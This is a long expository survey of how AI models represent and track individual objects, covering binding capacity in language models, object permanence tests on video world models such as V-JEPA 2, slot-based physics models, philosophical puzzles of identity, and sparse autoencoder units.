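These experiments use lists in which every name and item is different, so they don't include a textual equivalent of the identical cars, such as two people called Ann whom the text describes in the same way. Retrieval by content could not tell the two Anns apart, so a model would have to rely on position or pointers.

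### When two people share a word

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that a model can represent two people at one word without being able to use both representations freely. They gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." At the words about Bob, a probe could read both Bob's trait and Alice's, from largely separate directions in the activations. The model used the record of Alice at Bob's words to answer who came after her. But when the researchers changed that record, it didn't affect the model's answers about whether anyone was tall or what the tall person was called. For those questions, the model used only the record at Alice's own words.

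This limitation may explain why many models confuse who did what in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", where they have to attach two people to the word "food" and two to the word "drinks". Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance on such sentences, and several much larger models also made frequent mistakes. A model that stored only one of the two people at each word could answer two of the four possible questions and guess the others, for an average score of 75%, so a score near 75% doesn't show that a model kept all four facts apart. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually handled the difficult sentences too, and Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models may have developed more sophisticated ways of binding.

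### How many pairings a model can hold

Errors also increase with the number of pairings. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists that assigned a task to each of K people or things, added irrelevant text, and asked for one of the tasks. They defined a model's capacity as the smallest K at which its accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and its accuracy with one pairing. Among 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacity ranged from 3 to 24, the longest list in that test. The median was 3 for models trained with older methods and 16 for newer ones.

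The decline was gradual, so these numbers don't show that a model has a fixed set of places that suddenly fills up. In a more detailed test of models with up to about three billion parameters, the number of pairings at the halfway point grew roughly as the model's size to the power 0.82, so a model twice the size would hold about 1.8 times as many. But the data came from only eleven models in four families, and in the broader test one family showed almost no growth between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Measured capacity also depends heavily on the method. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 in the broader test and 38 in the detailed one.

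Low capacity is different from a preference for fewer objects. A model that loses track of which task belongs to the twelfth person may still represent twelve people, and the test doesn't reward it for positing eleven. The model fails to match facts to people. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their test doesn't measure whether a model can update those facts as the situation changes.

### Two names for one person

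In real texts, unlike the examples so far, one person can have several names and several people can share a name. A model that tracks individuals has to link the different names for one person and separate the people who share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, on sentences that mention people, places and organisations. They checked whether the vectors for all mentions of one entity form a cluster that excludes mentions of others. A model scores lower if its vectors for mentions of Barack Obama are scattered or mixed with those for Michelle Obama.

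The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1 when the same name referred to different things, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the American state, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one thing had several names. The data for the two cases were organised differently, so the difference in scores can't show that matching several names to one thing is harder than separating things that share a name. In Llama 2 7B, both scores were low at the first layer, where the vectors contain little beyond the word itself, and rose steeply by the eighth, after the model had combined the words with their context.

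Scores fell when the two names were spelled very differently. Sakata and colleagues measured this difference as the number of characters one must insert, delete or change to turn one name into the other, divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "Obama" into "Barack Obama" takes seven insertions, counting the space, and the longer name has twelve characters, so the difference is 7/12, or 0.58. All the models did noticeably worse when the difference was above 0.8. Llama 2 7B scored only about 0.5 on such pairs, which include "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés", two names for the same Spanish basketball team. Part of the models' success with more similar names may therefore come from shared spelling.

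The researchers also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions, chosen to best separate the known entities. The clusters show that the vectors contain information that distinguishes the entities, but they reveal less about how prominent that information is in the full vectors. Mentions of one team also tend to occur in similar sentences, about the same sport and players, so a cluster could reflect similar contexts as well as a single identity. A stricter test would use a story that introduces two invented people and later reveals that they are the same person, because nothing in the training data could have taught the model to group those names.

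## Do models keep track of an object they cannot see?

Photographs and lists of names leave out the moment that matters most for persistence, when the ball is behind the screen and nothing in view shows that it still exists. Psychologists use the term object permanence for continuing to represent an object while it is hidden. They test infants for it with the violation-of-expectation method, which compares how long infants look at possible and impossible events, as in Xu and Carey's experiments. In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman reported that five-month-olds already expect a hidden object to keep existing.

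To test a network that predicts video, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. Riochet and colleagues built the IntPhys benchmark from pairs of possible and impossible videos that test object permanence, constancy of shape and continuity of motion. A network judges a pair correctly if its error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50%. The ViT-H size of V-JEPA 2, a video model in the JEPA family, scores 84.2% on the 2019 version of IntPhys.

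A larger error shows that the video departed from the model's prediction, but not why. If a screen drops and the red ball behind it has gone, a network that had kept a record of the ball would make a large error, but so would one that had only learned that red rarely disappears from a scene. Hildebrandt and colleagues raised a similar objection to looking times. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, also point out that testing whether a model can tell plausible events from implausible ones does not directly measure whether it keeps track of an object. Success on other physics tests doesn't settle the question either. V-JEPA 2 came close to 100% on most of the short tests run by Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, but those tests leave out object permanence.

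In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) first tested whether V-JEPA 2's prediction error rose at moments in magic-trick films that people had rated as surprising. The error followed the amount of movement on screen instead. Only 3 of the 99 rated moments in one dataset fell within a second of a closed hand reopening, so this is better evidence about what drives the error than about hidden objects. The result led them to build a test that directly examines the model's prediction for the hidden region.

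### Two worlds that differ only where the model cannot see

V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns the visible patches of a video into vectors, and a predictor, which infers the vectors of the masked patches. Xie and Alanwar left both unchanged and gave them simple computer-generated clips in which a ball moves along a row at constant speed. Halfway through, the ball either carries on or vanishes. The two versions are identical until then and afterwards differ only in the strip along the ball's path.

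From that frame on, the researchers removed the strip from the encoder's input, so the predictor received the same information in both cases. They encoded each complete version and checked which one the predictor's output for the strip was closer to. They repeated this for 60 scenes, at each 0.27-second step. P(present) is the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball, not a probability that the model assigns to the ball being there.

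A bare choice between two versions doesn't show how close the choice was, so they also calculated a signed distance:

e = (distance to absent version − distance to present version) / (distance between the two versions).

If the prediction is 9 units from the version without the ball and 8 from the version with it, and the versions are 10 units apart, e is 0.1. e is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the version with the ball, −1 if it matches the other, and 0 if the two are equally far away.

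A predictor that fills the strip with background will nearly always be classified as predicting "absent", so a model without memory should not be expected to score 0.5. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran the same test on scenes in which no ball had appeared. In another control, the ball rolled out of the picture just as the masking began, to distinguish remembering a ball at this place from generally expecting the scene to contain one. They also scored a baseline that repeats the last visible view.

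### What V-JEPA 2 keeps

With the rest of the picture visible, ViT-H's P(present) for a moving ball was 0.92 in the first step when the ball was hidden and 0.00 in the next, 0.27 seconds later. When there had never been a ball, P(present) was 0.30 and then 0.00. With a ball, it fell from 0.58 to 0.00 for the smaller ViT-L and from 0.98 to 0.17 for the larger ViT-g, so a larger model did not solve the problem.

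Despite this drop, the prediction keeps a trace of the ball, but the trace is usually too weak to bring the prediction nearer to the version that contains one. ViT-H's e fell only from +0.014 to −0.030, while in scenes that had never contained a ball it was −0.094 at the second step. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lay along the line from the absent version, at 0, to the present version, at 1. After half a second it was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 without a ball and 0.87 for repeating the last view.

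The encoder's vectors contain much more information. A linear probe could tell from them without error whether there was a ball. In clips where an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away, a probe on the box's vectors could tell whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the 3.5 seconds afterward. But the encoder's probe, when applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second in the box and in none after that. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so its success doesn't show that it could carry the information forward from one clip to the next, as a robot's memory would have to.

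How long a model keeps track of the hidden ball also depends on what else is hidden. V-JEPA 2's training masks cover the same block in every frame and about 90% of the picture in total, whereas the main test hides a single strip, and only from a certain frame onward. With a block hidden throughout and a longer view of the approaching ball, ViT-H's P(present) was 0.52 at the second step and then fell to 0.30 or less. When the researchers also hid 90% of the remaining picture, P(present) stayed at 0.87 or above for 1.1 seconds. The other two model sizes still lost track of the ball within 0.3 seconds.

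The predictor may fill a gap from whatever surrounds it at the same instant, and use the past only when it has few neighbours to copy. Xie and Alanwar offer this as a hypothesis, since their tests don't isolate the cause, but another result fits it. When they uncovered the strip for the last four frames and showed the ball there, only the prediction for the step just before those frames changed, from 0.00 to 0.15. Someone who saw the ball before and after the gap would place it at the steps in between too.

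Predictions were better when the ball had stopped before it was hidden. From half a second on, ViT-H's prediction was nearer to the version with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, against 16% for ViT-L and 13% for ViT-g. Without a ball, the figure was at most 7%. All three models did much worse than a rule that just repeats the last view, which scored 97% to 98%. Leaving out the hidden ball gives a world model one object fewer but makes its predictions worse.

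### A ball inside a box

A container makes the task harder because the hidden ball moves with it. Xie and Alanwar closed an opaque box over the ball, either moved the box or left it in place, and opened it after 0.5 to 2.9 seconds. When the box opened, ViT-H's P(present) was at most 0.05 for a moving box and 0.17 for a stationary one.

They ran a related test on Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an NVIDIA model that turns video into discrete tokens and predicts the next ones from the past. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens for a box with a ball and a box without one, then subtracted the same comparison for a control. The result is in nats, and each extra nat multiplies the relative probability by about 2.7. When the control was a ball that had left the picture, a stationary box gave +20.7 nats after 1.07 seconds and +18.7 after 2.13, so Cosmos did give the box with the ball a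 higher probability relative to the control. A moving box gave −2.7 and −10.3.

This result depended on the choice of control. Xie and Alanwar's comparison of the moving box with a box that had never held a ball gave +20.1 nats, but a ball that had left the picture raised the probability of a ball in the box just as much. The increase may therefore not reflect memory of where the ball was, since Cosmos seems to have predicted a ball somewhere without tying it to the box. The negative figures remain unexplained, and the test used only 30 scenes per condition and ran the model below its normal resolution.

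VideoMAE, which is trained to fill in missing pixels, barely kept track of hidden objects, even without a container. Its large version kept track of the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds. Training a model to predict pixels can therefore leave it without object permanence, as can training it to predict representations.

### Better scores without better memory

Xie and Alanwar then trained ViT-H's predictor for 3,000 steps on synthetic scenes in which balls enter boxes that later open. P(present) for a ball in a moving box rose from at most 0.05 to 1.00, while both controls stayed at zero. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the same program generated the training and test scenes, but P(present) was still 0.85 to 0.97 against backgrounds from natural video. Training also made the predictor too likely to predict a ball. When the strip reappeared empty at the end of a clip, the predictor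 kept predicting a ball in the earlier frames for 1.6 seconds in most scenes.

The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without the container masks raised it slightly more but did not teach the model to keep a ball in a box, so the higher score doesn't show that the model had learned that hidden objects persist. The researchers compared three versions of this training without masks. Objects moved normally in the first, and nothing moved in the second. In the third, a program redrew every object at a random place in each frame, so no object could be followed.

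| Extra training for ViT-H | IntPhys, two frames of context | IntPhys, lowest error over several contexts | P(present), moving ball after 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 70.0% | 0.03 |
| Objects move | 94.3% | 93.3% | 0.88 |
| Nothing moves | 93.8% | 90.6% | 0.18 |
| Objects jump at random | 88.7% | 91.0% | 0.58 |

A model trained on scenes where nothing moves does almost as well on the benchmark as one trained on moving objects, yet it usually loses track of a moving ball within about a second. Training on scenes where nothing persists also raises the score, presumably because the model adapts to computer-generated images. The ranking of the last two training courses also depends on the scoring rule.

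The two measures differed even more in a test with films of real hands, each showing an open palm that then closed. In one version the palm held a coin when it closed, in another the coin disappeared before the hand closed, and in the third there was never a coin. A predictor trained without the second version learned the shortcut of predicting a coin in the reopened hand whenever the hand had held one earlier. After training on all three versions, which also updated the encoder, the model predicted a coin only when there should be one in all eight events from one held-out set. But its IntPhys score fell to about 27% in one run and 31% in another, well below chance.

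For these models, a better benchmark score is not evidence of better memory for hidden objects. A benchmark would be more informative if it measured predictions while the object is hidden and included controls such as the ball that leaves the picture. Xie and Alanwar's test has a similar weakness. The model trained on randomly jumping objects also kept a stationary hidden ball in at least 88% of scenes, although it could hardly have learned persistence from scenes in which nothing persisted. They acknowledge that their test can't separate persistence from copying or from familiarity with the images. They also couldn't reproduce published IntPhys scores under the second rule, and they have not yet run the paired test on real films of objects passing out of sight.

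### Still there, in the right place, and the same one

A model that handles a hidden ball correctly might represent that there is still a ball, that the ball is now at a particular place, or that it is the same ball that disappeared. These are separate abilities. To tell the first two apart, Xie and Alanwar added a version in which the ball stops where it was last seen. They trained ViT-H's predictor on natural video with masks that hide a region from some moment to the end of the clip. After 0.8 seconds, its prediction for a moving ball was nearest to the stopped ball in 77% of scenes and to the moving one in 18%. The model had learned that the ball was still there, but mostly put it in the wrong place. A ViT-L trained on internet-style video with masks that cover every frame put the ball in the right place in 72% of scenes.

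Yin and colleagues tested only whether models keep track of an unseen object's location. They gave ten models videos shot by a camera moving through motionless rooms, chose an object that had left the picture, and trained a probe to predict which direction the object lay in, relative to the camera's final position. The average error ranged from 33° to 71°, while random guesses would be off by 90° on average. Fast3R, which was built to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, did best, although it had seen some of the rooms in training. VideoMAE came second with an error of 36°, and V-JEPA 2 had an error of 45°.

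A probe can often guess where something is from the current view, since rooms have predictable layouts. This may explain why VideoMAE's rank seems to conflict with how little it kept in the ball test. When Yin and colleagues compared the full film with its last frame alone, the earlier frames reduced V-JEPA 2's error by 10° and VideoMAE's by 2°, a reduction too small to distinguish from zero. An accurate estimate of direction is therefore weak evidence of memory unless the earlier frames improve it.

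*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) makes the location test stricter and compares two ways of storing objects. Six blocks of different colours slide around a room and bounce off its walls. The models receive 70 frames, then only the camera's movements for 70 more steps, and must predict the exact floor cell of each block. FloWM, a learned world model, stores the room as a grid of features, with five copies that each shift at a different built-in velocity. The alternative is a hand-written tracker that stores a list of blocks, each with a position and a velocity.

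A probe that reads one cell of FloWM's grid at a time found 66% of the blocks that were out of view, while a large probe that reads the whole grid found 89%. Both scored about 96% on blocks in view. The larger probe evidently gets some of the hidden positions by combining features, so its score overstates how many hidden blocks the grid stores in the right cell. The tracker found 91% of the hidden blocks, but a simulator gave it nearly exact positions and the true outlines of visible blocks.

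The list of objects took up 14 kilobytes, compared with 5.6 megabytes for FloWM's memory. A list grows with the number of objects, whereas FloWM's memory grows with the area of the room and the number of velocities. FloWM has no copy for diagonal movement, and even after further training it found only 11% of diagonally moving blocks that were out of view, while the tracker found 93%. Both failed on blocks that moved two cells per step, and the tracker succeeded only after the researchers allowed it that speed too. Representing objects separately saved memory here, but the model still needed the right assumptions about how they move.

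*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested small models that predict tables of object positions instead of video. Signals related to object permanence grew stronger when an object was hidden. Suppressing those signals made predictions worse, but some of the controls had similar effects. The input was already divided into objects, so the models did not have to find them.

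None of these measurements tests whether a model identifies an object as the same one seen earlier. Xie and Alanwar's scenes contain one ball, so a model need not distinguish it from another. Yin and colleagues specify which object the probe should look for, and McMillen and Yilmaz's main test has one block of each colour. McMillen and Yilmaz did measure this in a side test with repeated colours and up to ten blocks, but for a hand-written tracker, not for FloWM. The tracker attached a sighting to the wrong block's record in 16% of matches when given the exact rule for how blocks bounce, and in 19% to 26% when using a learned rule.

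### Identical cups

Some tasks for video generators come closer. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WROP, a benchmark built from 150 kinds of animated scene, 90 on object permanence and 60 on solidity. A model receives the first 2.5 seconds of a scene and a written description, and must generate what follows. In one scene, three balls of different colours enter parallel tunnels. In the video Gemini Omni Flash generated, four came out. A model could get this scene right just by matching colours to lanes.

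In another scene, three identical cups stand on a turntable, with a ball under the front one. Half a turn moves that cup to the back. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly, but then lifted the cup now at the front and wrongly showed a ball under it. To get this right, a model has to keep track of which cup is which even though they look alike. Other WROP scenes include shell games and two identical covered carts that change places.

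The scores don't measure how well models do this. Twenty people compared pairs of generated videos, judging agreement with the description, natural movement and object permanence together. They made 361 comparisons across fourteen models and all kinds of scene, which is far too few to give a separate score for identical containers. Zhang and colleagues' own model, which they trained on the same kinds of scene, came third overall and first among models that directly continue a clip. They concede that differences in architecture may explain part of its lead.

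Combining these scenes with Xie and Alanwar's method would give a clearer test. Suppose two identical boxes stand side by side, and a coin goes into the left one before both close. The boxes then move on rails behind a low screen. In one version, the rails visibly cross, so the boxes swap places. In the other, the rails curve back, and each box returns to its own side. Both versions end with the same view of two closed boxes, but the coin should be on the right in the first and on the left in the second.

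The researcher would hide the inside of both boxes as they open and compare the model's prediction with a coin on the left and a coin on the right. A model that represents only that a coin is present would have no basis for favouring either side. One that stores only where the coin was last visible would predict the left both times and be right half the time. Only a model that represents the coin as staying in its box would be right in both versions. Starting the coin on the right in half the trials would cancel any preference for one side, and trials in which the coin visibly leaves before the boxes close would show whether the model predicts a coin regardless.

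A model could succeed even without a lasting record of the box, by using a rule that moves the coin's position along the rails. An intervention like Feng and Steinhardt's, which swapped the tags of two people in a text, could test for such a record. If the model stores a record for each box, swapping the two records while the boxes are hidden should make it expect the coin on the other side.

The coin is essential to the test. If two identical balls crossed behind a screen and nothing distinguished them before or after, every later frame would be the same whether they had swapped places or not. A model trained only to predict those frames would gain nothing by representing which ball was which, and no score based on its predictions could show whether it did.

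## Where division into persisting objects fails or misleads

After two identical balls cross behind a screen, one of them is still the ball that started on the left, even if no later frame depends on which one it is. In other cases, even an observer who saw everything couldn't say which later thing is the earlier one. Sometimes the world has no obvious units to count. In other cases, people misread the units in a trained model or give a system a goal that depends on those units.

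### Splitting and merging

An amoeba, A, reproduces by dividing into two daughters, B and C. Philosophers call this fission. Each daughter is related to A in the same way, so whatever makes B seem to be A makes C seem to be A too.

B and C can't both be A, because identity is transitive, which means that if x is y and y is z, then x is z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives this from Leibniz's law: if x is y, and y has the property of being identical with z, then x must have that property too. So if B were A and A were C, B would be C and there would be only one daughter, but there are two, and they can swim off in different directions.

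When an amoeba, A, divides into B and C, one could say that A survives as B and that C is new, but nothing about the daughters supports choosing B over C. One could also say that A stops existing. According to *Asexual Organisms, Identity and Vertical Gene Transfer*, David Hull and Elliott Sober both take this view of some kinds of fission, although Hull gives no argument for it. The obvious objection is that nothing died. A third answer, which relies on temporal parts, is that there were two amoebas all along and they shared their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork.

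| What happened to the original | Amoebas before | Amoebas after | Amoebas in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stopped existing | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| It survived as one daughter | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two amoebas shared their early stages | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A rule of positing the fewest objects would reject the first answer and leave a tie between one that makes an arbitrary choice and one that gives a strange count. That count is also useless for prediction. If each daughter later divides, there were four amoebas at the start, so a model could not count the amoebas on the slide now without information about future divisions.

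A world model can avoid the problem by recording descent instead of identity. It keeps separate records for A, B and C and notes that B and C both came from A. Two cells can come from one without contradiction, and recording this supports the predictions that matter, such as that a dye in A will turn up in both daughters. The extra records help here because a model with fewer would have to drop information needed for its predictions.

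Two drops of water that run together raise the same problem in reverse. The large drop can't be identical with both small ones, because then the small ones would have been identical with each other. The number of drops falls from two to one although no water is lost, so a model that treats every fall in the count as a disappearance will go wrong. When solid balls collide, however, their number should stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found generated videos in which it changed. Some of the models they tested followed hidden objects well but handled collisions poorly, while others did the reverse. A model needs information about kinds of object, such as drops and balls, to get the number right, as on Wiggins's view.

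### Replaced parts and shared matter

The ship of Theseus, on display in Athens, had its planks replaced one by one until none of the originals remained. Hobbes added a custodian who kept the old planks and reassembled them in their original arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution* gives a reason for identifying each ship with the original. A ship can survive gradual repair, which favours the repaired ship, and it can survive being taken apart and rebuilt, which favours the custodian's. They can't both be the original, because identity is transitive and they would then be the same ship as each other.

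In a related puzzle, a sculptor buys a lump of clay on Monday and shapes it into a statue of David on Tuesday. Because the lump existed on Monday and the statue did not, they are two things by Leibniz's law, yet on Tuesday they fill exactly the same space.

The most popular answer, held by Wiggins and others, accepts this conclusion: the clay constitutes the statue without being identical to it, so two objects coincide. Critics ask why the scales don't show 20 pounds when the lump and the statue each weigh 10. Defenders reply that the two share their parts and hence their weight, just as nobody adds the weight of a wall's bricks to the weight of its molecules. They have more trouble explaining how two things that are alike down to their atoms can differ in what they would survive. They also have no obvious reason to stop at two objects. One could add an "instatue", which exists only while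 the statue is indoors, and any number of similar objects that nobody has a word for.

On the temporal parts view, the statue is a stretch of the clay's history. The two overlap on Tuesday without being two complete things in one place. Allan Gibbard found a case that this doesn't cover. An artist makes the top and bottom halves of a statue separately and joins them, creating the statue and a new piece of clay at the same moment. The next day the artist smashes both to bits. The statue and the clay have exactly the same history, so a defender of temporal parts who thinks that things with the same parts are identical has to count one object. But the clay, unlike the statue, could have survived being squashed. David Lewis replied that the meaning of "could survive" depends on whether we call the object a statue or clay.

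Other philosophers appeal to kinds. Geach's relative identity allows the statue and the lump to be the same clay without settling whether they are the same in every way. Michael Burke holds that there is only one object on Tuesday and that its most demanding kind, statue, determines what it can survive. He concludes that the Monday lump stopped existing when the sculptor shaped it. On this view an artist could destroy a rock just by declaring it a work of art, which is hard to believe. Neither approach helps much with the ships, because both candidates are ships. If "the same ship" is transitive, relative identity gives the same contradiction as before.

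A last group of answers posits fewer objects. Peter Unger once argued that only things without parts exist, so there are no statues, just particles "arranged statuewise". Peter van Inwagen made an exception for living things. His view avoids a puzzle about a cup that loses its handle. If both the cup and the cup minus its handle existed before the break, they would occupy the same space after it. Van Inwagen denies that arbitrary parts like the cup minus its handle exist, and he denies that cups exist too. One could reject arbitrary parts but keep cups, and that would also exclude the left half of Wentworth's bottle.

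Denying that statues exist barely simplifies a world model, however. The model still has to represent that the particles are arranged statuewise and that squashing them would end that arrangement. Roderick Chisholm's version may even add objects. He held that an object can't survive the loss of any part, so a ship that has 100 planks replaced one at a time is a series of 101 ships.

A model can represent the statue and its clay with one record of position and weight, if it also stores what each can survive. Two records also work if the model stores the fact that the statue and the clay share the same matter. Otherwise, a robot adding up weights would count the same 10 pounds twice. For the two ships, the model can record where each plank is and how each ship came about, which is enough to predict what will happen to both. An owner or a museum may still care which ship is the original, but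 more observations of the planks wouldn't settle that question. It would take a legal rule or a convention.

### Stuff without units

Water, snow and gold, unlike ships, can be counted only after someone chooses a unit, such as a drop or a bar. A network with a fixed set of slots still has to divide a stream of water among them.

*SlotPi* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a slot-based model that predicts videos of solid objects, of fluids, and of objects floating on water. The model used six slots for the floating-object scenes. Each scene had three to five objects, so in the fullest scenes one slot remained for all the water. The model scored better than two other slot-based models at grouping and predicting the objects, but those scores leave out the background, which includes the water. The water still affects how the objects move. In one video, a red block changed the flow around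 it, which made a yellow block turn.

Wan and colleagues used 1,024 slots for a fluid with nothing floating in it, because "no objects are present". Each slot received a two-by-two patch of the frame's 64-by-64 grid of points. The model's typical error was 0.28, against 0.44 and 0.83 for two well-known networks without slots. This shows that the design can handle fluids, but not that slots help, because the model also contains a component based on the physics of energy and momentum. Wan and colleagues don't report results for six slots on the pure fluid. Each of the six would have had to summarise a large region in one vector, and the boundaries between regions would have been arbitrary.

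Each of the 1,024 slots starts from a fixed patch of the picture, and water flows from patch to patch, so the slots are also not objects in the sense used for balls. A simulator can instead use units that move with the fluid. *Hybrid Neural-MPM for Interactive Fluid Simulations in Real-Time* (2025) represents the fluid as many particles, and a network predicts each particle's motion from its recent past and from the energy and momentum it exchanges with its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes similar simulators for sand-like materials and soft solids. For soft solids, the units can be points on a mesh, placed more densely where the material is changing most.

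These particles persist, and the simulator can follow each one, but they don't correspond to natural parts of the water. An engineer might represent the same cup of water with 1,000 particles or 100,000, and neither number would be wrong. Sand does have natural units, but there are usually too many grains to track, so a simulated grain may stand for thousands of real ones. A piece of cloth is a single object, but it takes many mesh points to describe its folds. In all these cases, the number of units depends on how accurate the predictions must be and how much computation is available.

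*World Models* notes that the computation needed to model interactions between every pair of slots grows with the square of the number of slots. Six slots form 15 pairs, while 1,024 form 523,776. Particle simulators reduce this computation by connecting only neighbouring particles.

A fluid needs more units than a scene of solid objects, but these units need not be objects. A field that gives the speed and pressure at every point would be enough, and nothing in it has to persist. Treating the number of units as the number of objects can therefore mislead, even when the objects are solid. *HCLSM* (2026) reports a model that kept all 32 of its slots active in scenes with three objects.

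### Particles without labels

Water lacks units at everyday scales, but at a small enough scale there are molecules and electrons to count. Quantum physics, however, makes it doubtful that there is any fact about which electron is which.

Suppose two particles of the same type can each be in one of two states. If the particles had labels, there would be four arrangements: both in the first state, both in the second, particle 1 in the first and particle 2 in the second, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) explains that quantum physics never counts the last two as different. This leaves three arrangements for bosons, such as photons, and only one for fermions, such as electrons, which can't share a state. The arrangements in each case are equally probable, so the chance of finding one particle in each state is 1/2 for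 labelled particles, 1/3 for bosons and 1 for fermions.

| Type of particle | Both in the same state | One in each state | Total arrangements | Chance of one in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Bosons | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Fermions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of superfluous distinctions grows quickly with the number of particles. Ten labelled particles, each in one of two states, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, while ten identical bosons have only 11, one for each possible number of particles in the first state, from 0 to 10. Specifying an arrangement takes 10 bits with labels and about 3.5 without, so the labels would add about 6.5 bits that don't improve any prediction.

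Born, Heisenberg and other early quantum physicists inferred that quantum particles of the same kind, such as electrons, aren't individuals. This view became known as the Received View. Hermann Weyl wrote that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron". He compared the particles to identical twins called Mike and Ike, neither of whom could keep an identity that would let him claim to be Mike.

The inference is weaker than it looks. Swapping two bosons in the mathematics leaves their joint state the same, and a state with this property never loses it. Fermion states have a corresponding property, which is also permanent. One can therefore treat the particles as individuals that can only ever be in certain joint states, and this gives the same numbers of arrangements. The philosopher of physics Steven French argues that the statistics are compatible with both accounts, so the physics doesn't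 settle whether the particles are individuals. The contrast with ordinary balls is also less sharp than it seems. One can describe two balls in two boxes without labelling the balls, by listing only how many are in each box, as long as one gives "one in each" twice the weight of each other arrangement.

Some philosophers defend individuality through relations, as Saunders did for Black's two spheres. Two electrons can have opposite spins, and nothing has a spin opposite to its own. Others start from laboratory practice, where physicists can easily distinguish an electron in their detector from one in the Andromeda galaxy. On this view the labels in the equations don't refer to particles, and we should identify a particle by its properties, such as its location. That works for fermions, but there are often many incompatible ways to identify the particles in the same pair, and we often can't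 follow a particle through a collision with another of its type. *Quantum Individuality* (Dieks 2023) describes a version in which particles aren't fundamental but emerge from something else. Once they have emerged, they are distinguishable and have identities.

A model of these particles can posit less by dropping their labels, but it should keep the number in each state. Quine's rule of merging whatever a theory can't tell apart, if applied carelessly, would turn two photons in the same state into one and get their total energy wrong. Some logicians have built a version of set theory for unlabeled collections, which can have a definite number of members even though the members can't be put in order. If Dieks is right, the most basic model would contain no particles, but a physicist using a detector would still want to count them.

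### Misreading the units inside a network

People can also go wrong when they try to find out which units a trained network uses. Many researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty,

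where the penalty is higher when more latents are active and λ sets how much this matters. The latents often have a recognisable meaning, such as "text about rugby". Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal the network's true units.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call units canonical if the set is unique and complete and the units can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They also studied two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

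The researchers compared dictionaries of different sizes by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error fell, the added latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rose, the smaller SAE already had similar latents and the reconstruction now included the same information twice, so they replaced the old latents with the new one. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched.

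Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and its latents weren't just broader versions of those in the larger one.

Larger dictionaries had the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 latents from the first, to see whether these were made of simpler parts. On average it used about four parts for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. To check their descriptions of the parts, the researchers gave a language model those for a single latent and asked which of five latents they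 came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

The sparsity penalty helps to explain compound latents such as "blue square". Six latents are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but each coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, each coloured shape activates only one. The penalty increases with the number of active latents, so it favours the larger dictionary.

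The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so much of each latent remains unexplained. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and none of the largest SAEs, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. But their results still show that the number of latents in an SAE isn't the number of things its network represents. A latent is also a poor candidate for an individual object. Two identical red balls could activate the same latents for "red" and "ball", so a list of active latents might not show that there were two.

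### Choosing a dictionary by its length

If no dictionary size is correct, one might choose the size that gives the shortest description of the activations, as *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes. Describing one set of activations to someone who already has the dictionary means specifying which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents, naming each active one takes up to log₂ D bits, and stating its strength takes a few more. The description therefore gets longer when more latents are active at once or when the dictionary is larger.

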